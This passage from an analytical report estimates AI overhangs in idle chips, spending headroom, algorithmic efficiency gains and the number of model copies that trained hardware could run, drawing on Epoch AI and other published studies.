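The table compares three possible releases. For idle time, ordinary growth means the 2.6-fold annual growth of the world's stock. For training, it means the fivefold annual growth of the largest runs, starting from the extrapolated run of 5×10^27 FLOP.

| Source of extra compute | Overhang factor | Ordinary growth it equals | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
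| Idle time on installed AI chips | 1.25–1.7 | 3–6 months | Repairs and uneven demand |
| One leading developer's whole fleet, used for one run | 5–8 | 12–16 months | Lost customers and experiments |
| All the world's running AI chips, used for one run | 40–50 | Just over 2 years | Owners, contracts and national borders |

The figures rule out a large reserve of idle AI chips. Companies bought most of their AI chips within the past year, specifically for AI, because the software already worked well enough to justify the expense. This does not fit the original overhang story, in which hardware piles up while researchers search for the missing software.

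A leading developer could suddenly increase the compute it uses for training. If it decided that one very large run was worth more than its current business, it could reassign its fleet in weeks and finish a 100-day run within four or five months. The run would be about as large as the trend predicts for a year or so later. It would have to be spread over at least four sites the size of Colossus 2, and the developer would stop serving its customers in the meantime. The developer is more likely to reassign only its research chips, which would increase its training compute by a factor of 2.5 to 4.

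Reaching the much larger factor of 40 to 50 would require someone to control chips across many companies. A government might do so in an emergency, but it would still need to connect dozens of sites and could not reach chips in rival countries. A buyer would have to outbid existing customers as their contracts ended, which would probably take several years and so resemble the gradual consolidation already under way.

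The figures better support a hardware overhang in AI Impacts' sense, in which existing chips could run many powerful systems once someone has the software. Separate copies of a model do not need to exchange results constantly, so their owner can place them in any data center with enough chips for a single copy. Cloud companies could move customers to the new system one contract at a time, and many customers would ask for it. The 33 million to 42 million H100-equivalents in operation therefore count toward this kind of overhang, although all of them are already used for other work.

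## Estimating how fast AI budgets could grow

Almost every AI chip already has a user, so a developer that wants far more compute must outbid someone or pay for new chips. A spending overhang is the room that developers have to multiply their AI budgets quickly. The best-known estimate of one dates from summer 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3.

### A thousandfold estimate from 2020

In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million in compute to train, plus perhaps $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and $20 billion on capital projects such as data centers. Jones thought any of them could spend $1 billion or more on a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 once its executives began to see language models as a business. Waymo, a self-driving car company,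 was already raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from the market.

Cheaper computing could add another factor of ten. The $5 million estimate was based on a price of about $1,000 for a day of calculation at 10^15 operations per second. Jones calculated that consumer graphics chips could in principle do the same work for $25, but suspected other bottlenecks would prevent anyone from reaching that price. Together, the two factors gave a possible increase of 100 to 1,000 times in the very near term. Jones feared that the first hundredfold projects were months away.

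A further thousandfold increase, to $1 trillion for a single model, seemed possible only if governments paid or if AI created companies far larger than any that then existed. Jones cited the precedent of the Apollo programme, whose share of national income would be about $1 trillion today.

### How the estimate turned out

Jones was right that the money existed, but developers took years to spend it. Jones's figures imply that GPT-3 took about 4×10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 50 times as much, at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). Grok 4 reached about 1,200 times GPT-3's training compute in July 2025. The thousandfold increase took five years, at about 0.6 orders of magnitude per year.

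Training compute grew more slowly after GPT-3 than before it. Jones reported that it had been doubling every three and a half months, or growing about elevenfold a year. Since 2020 it has grown fivefold a year.

Budgets rose on a similar schedule. According to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, a hundred times Jones's figure for GPT-3, and about $5 billion on all its research compute, a thousand times Jones's figure. Since most research compute goes to experiments, the cost of the largest single run grew much less than the research budget.

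One reason for the delay was limited chip supply, which Jones had listed as a constraint. GPT-3 needed chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data center sales, so a run a hundred times larger would have taken about a full quarter's supply. Another reason was doubt that larger models would keep improving. A commenter under the post argued that Google's researchers had this doubt and that money could not change it. Chip purchases surged most in 2023, after ChatGPT had attracted a huge number of users.

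Jones also underestimated how much the companies would eventually spend, because the post assumed budgets of their existing size. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports planned capital spending for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google and $170 billion at Microsoft. Together, that is about ten times what Jones counted for the three companies in 2020.

### What developers spend now

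Estimating today's headroom first requires figures for current spending on the largest training run and on AI infrastructure as a whole. The cost of the largest run is harder to establish. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to put the most expensive run with a public estimate in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. For newer runs, extrapolation gives a wide range. An earlier Epoch AI study of 45 leading models found that costs grew 2.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 3.5-fold. Starting from $5 million in 2020, the cost would reach about $1.5 billion by the end of 2026 at the first rate and about $17 billion at the second.

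OpenAI's budget allows a narrower estimate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research, and final training runs still take a tenth of research compute, those runs would cost about $2.5 billion in total. A second method starts from the extrapolated run of 5×10^27 FLOP, which would use about 880,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. At the average price implied by OpenAI's budget and the likely size of its fleet, the run would cost $3 billion to $4 billion. A reasonable working figure is $3 billion, though the true cost could be half or double that.

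Infrastructure spending is much better documented. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion in 2027.

| | 2020 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest run | $5 million (GPT-3) | About $3 billion |
| Yearly capital spending of the large cloud companies | About $60 billion (three companies) | $720–740 billion (four companies) |
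| Number of such runs this could pay for | 12,000 | About 240 |
| Cost of a run 1,000 times as expensive | $5 billion | $3 trillion |

In 2020 one rich company could have paid for a thousandfold increase in training costs out of its existing budget. The same increase today would cost about three times the world's yearly AI capital spending. A single developer could still pay for a tenfold increase, to $30 billion, which is less than OpenAI's compute budget for the year. But training costs ordinarily grow tenfold in 22 months.

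### Ceilings on spending

The next step is to ask how far each possible limit would let spending rise, and by when.

Revenue is the simplest limit. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue was 1.72 times as much. Even if it had spent all of that revenue on compute, it could have bought only 72% more at the same price. Buying in a hurry also raises the price. Revenue had been 2.08 times compute spending in the second quarter, and Anthropic blamed the fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

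The cloud companies are closer to this limit than they were a year ago. Epoch AI found that capital spending at the five largest was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew 23%. It projected that capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they brought in. A fine and inventory purchases contributed to Google's shortfall, but the general direction matches the projection.

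Companies can spend more than their revenue by borrowing or selling shares. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans for data centers and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the programme when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Broadcom, which supplies the chips along with Google, guaranteed $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on a riskier portion without the guarantee. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on growth. Companies with weaker credit may disagree. An article in The Information about a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies calls capital the main bottleneck.

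Credit can also shrink quickly. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread. With the Anthropic loans, for example, Broadcom would lose a major customer and owe lenders up to $29 billion if Anthropic stopped paying.

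A fall in share prices cost investors about $3 trillion in early November 2026. Some commentators blamed the US midterm elections, which brought in candidates hostile to data centers, but MacCarthy and Klaus (*The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, 2026) blame doubts about revenue. They point out that AI shares had been falling since October, when the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. The timing supports their explanation, though both causes may have played a part. Either would lower the ceilings on AI budgets, since hostile voters can block building sites and doubtful investors can withhold money.

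The fall came as Anthropic was preparing to go public. According to MacCarthy and Klaus, the company had cut the valuation it was seeking from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion, which they take as a sign that investors do not expect AI use to keep growing exponentially. Even so, selling 5% of the company at a $1.4 trillion valuation would raise $70 billion, enough to pay for about 21 months of compute at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

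National income sets a much higher limit. Epoch AI estimated in May that worldwide AI capital spending would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output and equal to 3% of US output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in computing infrastructure inside the United States lower, at 1.4% of US output in the first quarter, twice its previous share.

Extra money helps only if it leads to more chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) identifies high-bandwidth memory as an increasingly tight constraint. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts this memory at 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. When memory makers cannot expand quickly, a larger budget mostly raises prices. Buyers have also reserved much of the future supply. Google alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September for equipment, energy and other needs.

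Chips then need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Local opposition may cause further delays. MacCarthy and Klaus report that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November.

### Which ceiling comes first

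Suppose a developer with Anthropic's finances wants ten times its current compute by the end of 2027. It spends $40 billion a year on compute, earns $68 billion and has 5.5 gigawatts of capacity, the middle of outside forecasts for Anthropic at the end of 2026. If Anthropic's compute has grown fourfold this year, that capacity powers about 4.8 million H100-equivalents.

Converting each ceiling into a multiple of current compute makes them comparable. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year, and Berg and Ho assume that chips do 1.4 times as much work per unit of electricity. If the developer spent all its revenue on compute, it would spend 1.7 times as much as now and get about 2.5 times the compute.

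| Ceiling | Assumption for 2027 | Multiple of current compute |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue alone | All current revenue goes to compute | 2.5 |
| Power and buildings | 12 gigawatts by the end of the year | 3.1 |
| Credit | Lenders fund $305 billion of new data centers at $38 billion per gigawatt | 3.4 |
| Chips | The developer gets a third of the roughly 60 million H100-equivalents that arrive in time | 5.2 |
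| Revenue and shares | All current revenue, plus a $70 billion share sale | 5.2 |
| National income | 1% of US output goes to this one developer | 12 |

Revenue sets the lowest limit on spending, but the developer can raise that limit within weeks by selling shares or borrowing. Power and buildings set the next lowest limit, which the developer can do little to raise within a year because any large data center due to open in 2027 is already under construction. The 12-gigawatt figure is one reading of OpenAI's forecast for 2027, which Epoch AI reports as "low double-digit" gigawatts. The developer could exceed 12 gigawatts by taking over buildings that other companies have leased, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but this wouldn't increase the world's total capacity.

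The limit of 3.1 is below the fourfold yearly growth that OpenAI achieved through 2025. A developer in this position therefore has almost no spending overhang over a single year, because even with unlimited money it would struggle to keep up its usual pace. The credit and power limits are too close to say confidently which would apply first, but the conclusion is the same either way.

With more time, developers can add buildings and power plants, and the cost to the whole economy becomes the main limit. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold yearly growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output. That would be affordable only if AI itself greatly boosted the economy.

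### An emergency national programme

A government could push past some of these limits. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a US national AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo could complete a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of national output at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo took 0.8%, or about $244 billion. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from 5×10^27 FLOP in late 2026, the project's run would be eight times the size expected by the end of 2027, or about 15 months ahead of the trend.

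Very little of this gain would now come from public money. The four large cloud companies already spend about three times Apollo's share, and another $244 billion would raise the world's AI capital spending by only a quarter. The government would contribute mainly through its power to compel. It could make competing companies pool their chips, which Berg and Ho think would by itself make the largest project four to five times bigger. It could also give data centers priority for electricity. They estimate that the full run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it.

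Their timetable assumed three years of heavy investment, so a project that began today would not meet it. Developers also need trial runs before a very large run, and these take time however many chips are available. If the emergency were a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, the government might lose its chip supply just when it wanted to expand.

### If spending falls

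The existing chips would remain in place during a slump. If sales in 2027 fell to half their 2026 level, the world's stock of AI chips would still grow by about 30%. Owners who could not find tenants at today's prices would accept less, because they have already paid most of their costs. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the owner writes off the servers over six years, as Google does, and the building over twenty, the full cost is about $5.7 billion a year. Rents could therefore fall to about a sixth of this full cost before the owner would save money by switching the machines off.

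At such prices, a developer with $3 billion for one training run could buy six times as much compute, equal to about 13 months of ordinary growth. This would be a hardware overhang much like the original one. It would also restore some of the spending overhang of 2020, because companies that had cut their budgets could quickly raise them again.

Several things would limit the effect. Developers would probably be short of money in the same slump, so the buyers might be governments or companies with large cash reserves. Long leases would keep many chips off the market. Anthropic, for example, has committed to some of its chips for five years. Manufacturers would also cut production, so the surplus would shrink as older chips wore out.

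MacCarthy and Klaus expect a slowdown to make training more expensive and push developers to serve customers with their existing models. That is plausible if voters and regulators block new data centers while demand stays strong, because computing capacity would then become scarcer. Hardware becomes cheap only when demand falls faster than supply. There is little sign of such a fall in demand as of late 2026, since chip rental prices have risen this year and the cloud companies plan to spend more in 2027.

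## Estimating how much better algorithms could be

Even when chips, power and credit are close to their limits, a better method can get more out of the machines developers already have. This algorithmic overhang is the hardest of the four stocks to measure, because nobody can count methods that haven't been found yet. Most of the evidence is indirect and historical. It covers how much less computing a task needed once better software existed, and how long good ideas were within reach before anyone used them.

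### New software on old machines

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, with 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, worked out how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level by running Stockfish 8, a program from about two decades after that match.

Hippke simulated old hardware by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could examine in each game. The program played 10,000 matches against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs. The results gave each speed an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, and Hippke used old benchmarks to match each speed to the processors of a particular year. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level, about 2,850 Elo, at 68 million instructions per second, slightly below the 70 million that an Intel 486 desktop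 computer from 1994 could run. Hippke added in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) that Stockfish would have reached about 3,000 on a typical PC of 1997.

Hippke put the overhang at two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The overhang was smaller on even older machines, because no program can do much with very few calculations. The speed estimates could be off by 20% to 50%, which hardly matters for a factor of 100 or more. Memory is a bigger problem, because Hippke gave the simulated machines more than very old computers may have had. Neural networks also performed worse on slow hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which is built around a neural network and is the closer comparison for today's AI, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000, and the larger networks might not have run on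 old machines at all.

The experiment shows that a 1994 computer could have run such a program, but not that programmers at the time were close to writing it. Even a thousandfold overhang amounts to only 0.15 orders of magnitude per year if it is released over 20 years.

Results in other fields vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several. One experiment used SAT problems, in which a program must determine whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. Programs from 2019 on 1999 computers solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Karpathy used modern techniques to retrain a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and cut its errors by 60% without making it larger. But a study of more than 100 families of algorithms found that many had stagnated,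 and that for problems of moderate size only 30% to 43% had improved faster than hardware. Because results vary this much between fields, a large overhang in chess is weak evidence of one in AI training.

### How fast training gets cheaper

For language models, researchers usually measure how fast the compute needed for a fixed result falls. Ho and colleagues collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and training data:

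L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's error when it predicts the next token, N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other terms are constants that the researchers estimate. To capture better algorithms, they let the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the year of publication, so a newer model performs as though it had more parameters or training tokens than it does. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates together give the gain in effective compute. They estimate that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That matches the threefold yearly gain Sevilla cited.

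Later estimates range much more widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) compares several and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The guess includes gains from better algorithms, from better data and from training after the main run. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), guessed about fourfold. Amodei runs Anthropic and can see unpublished results, but he did not explain how he reached the figure.

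Estimates vary partly because developers publish little about the compute they use, so some trend lines pass through only a handful of models. Researchers also measure different things. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) measured how quickly developers can match a level of capability that someone else has already reached. The median was 16-fold a year, and Scher expected about 20-fold over the following year, with a range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

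Catching up is easier partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. But the larger model has to be trained first, so distillation alone would not let the leading developer build something stronger than its best model with the same compute. Using the catch-up rate to predict a leap at the frontier therefore overstates the stock of possible algorithmic improvements.

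*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates these effects using data on 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Methods that spread across the industry cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Over the whole period, the training compute of the top models grew almost 5,000-fold, and greater compute accounts for 80% to 90% of their performance.

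Mertens and colleagues also found that models from the same company can differ greatly in how much they get from their compute. Among models from the ten main developers, after adjusting for company and date, those at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. This is a poor estimate of how much companies would gain by applying their best methods to all their models, because the gap partly reflects models that developers tuned for a particular kind of task.

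### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023 that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate reductions would give 21.7. Even with published estimates for the improvements they had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

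They found most of the missing gain when they compared designs at different scales. Before 2017 the standard design for language was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Nearly all language models now use the Transformer, which compares all the tokens in a passage at once. As compute increases, the Transformer's error falls faster, so its advantage grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one fairly high error level, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which takes more compute. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

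Correcting how developers divide compute between model size and training text also brings a gain that grows with scale. For a run of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, the two changes together reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300, out of a total reduction of 3,360. GPT-4 used more than a thousand times as much compute as a run of that size. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the 2023 figures extend a trend across five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change them a lot.

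If the finding is right, better software would have helped old hardware by much less than a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues think algorithmic progress may have produced only about a 20-fold gain for a run of 10^16 FLOP. Moore's law (a doubling every two years) would improve hardware 32-fold over ten years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another possible reason why so many gains need large runs. Developers had more compute every year, so they may have looked for methods that suited it. If their compute had stayed fixed, they might have found more methods that worked at small scale.

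In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much small training runs have improved. They combined model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years, using at most 10^19 FLOP per run. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. When both changed together, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Small runs have improved steadily, but at about half the yearly rate that Ho and colleagues found. Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same web crawl, so this source of improvement is finite.

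The table lists the main estimates, from slowest to fastest.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Answering easy test questions, in small runs | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text, with compute growing each year | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text | About 3 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | Reaching a score on a broad knowledge test | 3 to 4 times |
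| Amodei | Training a model of a given quality | About 4 times |
| Epoch AI | Reaching a given capability, counting all training | About 10 times |
| Scher | Matching an existing model | 16 to 20 times |

If one of these rates already includes gains that depended on more chips, multiplying it by growth in chips counts those gains twice. The lower figures are the safer guide to what developers could achieve with fixed compute, although they leave out the recent gains from training models to reason.

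Scale also affects how large a future jump could be. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a method that would save a factor of 3 today might save a factor of 100 if discovered later, when training runs were much larger. But the method would also be harder to miss at that scale. In 2026, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers would soon notice. A long delay is therefore unlikely for ideas that resemble things people already try, but not necessarily for ideas that nobody has thought to test.

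AI systems could also shorten the search. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems doing AI research on a fixed stock of chips. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over research tasks fast enough and each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the amount of research a chip can do. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort yields 1.07 doublings of research per chip, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations, including 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains and none of the fifth with the slowest. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for training runs and experiments, so the true chance of continued acceleration is lower if the best methods can be identified only in large runs.

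### How long good ideas went unused

If researchers tend to find ideas soon after those ideas become useful, there should be few missed ideas. Three cases give a rough sense of the delay.

In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for balancing model size against training text, and it led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they used. DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022. The mistake wasted almost no compute in runs of about 10^20 FLOP, but GPT-3 had used thousands of times more. Ho and colleagues estimate that the correction cuts the compute needed for the largest runs by a factor of two to four, or 8 to 15 months of algorithmic progress at a rate of threefold a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that nobody found the mistake earlier because it hardly mattered until runs became huge, and because finding it required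 many expensive runs.

The Transformer is harder to date. Its central component, attention, appeared in translation systems in 2014, and the full design followed in 2017. Computers in 2014 could have trained small Transformers, with a gain of perhaps 10-fold to 30-fold over LSTMs. The gains in the hundreds and thousands required much larger, later training runs.

In the third case, the idea was familiar but early models were too weak to use it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it reaches a correct answer. A model that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from. Epoch AI thinks this kind of training would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2 but became valuable at the scale of GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the delay was around 18 months. On some tests, the method improved results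 about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

In these cases, researchers took 18 months to three years to find ideas that then saved a factor of 2 to 30. The sample is biased toward short delays because it contains only ideas that someone has found. A method that has been feasible since 2015 but is still unknown would have a longer delay and cannot appear in the sample.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

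In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American models on some important tasks. DeepSeek said it cost $5.6 million to train. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model. Nvidia's share price fell about 17% as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

V3 combined several ways of saving computation and memory. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) explains that V3 contains 256 small networks called experts and sends each token to eight of them. V3 also stores its record of the preceding text in a compressed form, which cuts the memory for that record by up to 93.3%. It can predict more than one token at a time and does many of its calculations with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory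 than longer ones. DeepSeek had already tested the experts and the compressed record in its previous model, V2.

*LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that training DeepSeek-V3 took 55 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and used 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × N × D, where N is the 37 billion active parameters and D is the number of tokens, gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3, which probably explains most of the difference.

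The $5.6 million covers only the final, successful run. As Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to Congress, it leaves out the hundreds of experiments DeepSeek needed before that run. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. Comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend on all their research is therefore misleading.

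Amodei also calculated what V3 should have cost to train if costs had followed their usual trend. His company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, for a few tens of millions of dollars. If costs fall fourfold a year, an equally good model should have been three to four times cheaper to train by the end of 2024. V3 was somewhat worse, a difference Amodei put at a factor of two in compute, so it should have been about eight times cheaper than Sonnet. He concluded that V3 was, at best, as cheap as the trend predicted.

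Amodei led a competitor and was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But independent data support his view. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's models got 2.3 times as much from their compute as small developers' models did, while Microsoft's got about 60 times as much. DeepSeek's engineers made real improvements, but V3 is not evidence of a large overhang that everyone else had missed.

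R1 added reinforcement learning to V3 and performed about as well as o1 at reasoning. Amodei thought producing it from V3 had probably been very cheap, because few developers had yet spent much on this kind of training and a small amount brought large gains. R1 appeared only four months after the first version of o1, and Epoch AI thinks distillation from other companies' models may have helped. The leading developers seem to copy each other's methods within months, so one developer is unlikely to keep a large number of methods to itself for long.

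DeepSeek has continued to change how its models handle earlier text. *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* (Raschka, 2026) describes another form of compressed attention in DeepSeek's V4 model. Most of the 2026 designs it discusses look like small changes to the Transformer, though some are intricate.

### A fast algorithm that everyone missed

In October 2026 AI systems found a much faster way to solve 3-SAT, a version of the SAT problem in which each condition involves at most three variables. Computer scientists had studied 3-SAT for decades. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that the time needed to solve its hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables, n, and many results showing that other problems are hard had assumed this. OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI on 26 October, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer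 science* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic reported that one of its models had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human help.

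This is a clear case of a better algorithm going undiscovered even though many able people knew the problem. The simpler proofs suggest that human researchers might have found it much earlier. The case also shows that a widely used assumption that no better method exists can be wrong, and AI may uncover other overlooked methods.

The discovery does not by itself reduce the computation needed to train AI, because training does not involve solving 3-SAT. Developers train a model by repeatedly making small adjustments to its parameters, and nearly all the computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. They could in principle write the search for the best parameters as a SAT problem, but it would need a variable for every bit of every parameter, and many more to describe how the model processes its training text. For V3, the problem would have trillions of variables.

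An algorithm can also be faster in theory without helping at any practical problem size. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old method takes 2^(0.4n) steps and a new one takes 2^(10n ÷ log2(n)). The new method's exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually becomes faster, but only when log2(n) exceeds 25. That is about 34 million variables, where both methods would need a number of steps with around four million digits. The same check applies to the algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published. The hypothesis also concerned only the hardest cases, and existing SAT programs solve many large practical problems by exploiting patterns in them.

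### The brain and physical limits

Some people infer a large algorithmic overhang from the efficiency of the human brain. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a modern data center needs as much electricity as a small city, while a human needs about as much as a large light bulb. They conclude that AI could become much more efficient.

A person uses about 100 watts, including physical activity. A copy of a model that runs on eight H100-equivalents uses about 9 kilowatts, or as much as 90 people, and it can usually serve several users at once. This estimate uses OpenAI's ratio of power to computing capacity: its 1.9 gigawatts supported about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts each. A one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as 10 million people, but it does far more than run one copy.

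Part of that gap comes from hardware. Brain cells store and process information in the same place, while chips spend much of their energy moving data to and from memory. Software can't change the physical design of an existing chip such as an H100. Any gain that requires new kinds of chips must wait until companies design and manufacture them, so it isn't part of an overhang in existing hardware.

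The brain is stronger evidence that learning could require much less data. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day for 20 years would hear about 220 million words, while V3 trained on almost 70,000 times as many tokens. The comparison favors people in some ways, because they also learn by seeing and acting, and evolution shaped their brains before they were born. Even so, the difference is very large. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that developers have made much progress on it in recent years and thinks they have mainly given their models broader and better data.

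Byrnes expects a future kind of AI to learn with little training data and very little compute. He thinks researchers who work with one type of system soon come close to the best it can do, and he estimates that changes to the core learning method since the Transformer have reduced training compute by only about a factor of 10. If he is right, any large overhang lies in a different type of system, and past rates of progress are of little use in estimating it. The small gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured support his claim about the limits of a single type of system, but his claim that another type could need far less compute depends on a system that nobody has built.

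Physics allows much more efficient computers. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum energy that erasing one bit of information must release, which is about 3×10^-21 joules at room temperature. An H100 running at its full rated speed and drawing 1.1 kilowatts uses about 6×10^-13 joules for each 8-bit operation, or around 200 million times that minimum. Each operation involves many bits, so the true margin is smaller, but still very large. Like the brain's low power use, though, this margin is mostly evidence of room for better hardware, not better algorithms.

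For a given method on existing chips, the limits are much closer. As Byrnes notes, developers can't use more than 100% of a chip's speed or store a number in less than one bit. A developer whose chips run at a third of their rated speed could gain at most a factor of three from better use. Moving from 8-bit to 1-bit numbers might give another factor of eight if chips could take full advantage of it, which current ones cannot. The combined gain would be a factor of 24. To gain more, developers need methods that require fewer operations, and nobody knows how few would be enough.

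## Calculating how many copies of a trained model can run

A short calculation gives a rough estimate of how many copies of a trained model can run on the hardware used to train it. BlueDot Impact's *Counting AGIs* argues that this number affects how much AGI would change the world. If AGI is so expensive that its owners can run only a few copies, the world would at first hardly change. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

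### From training compute to copies

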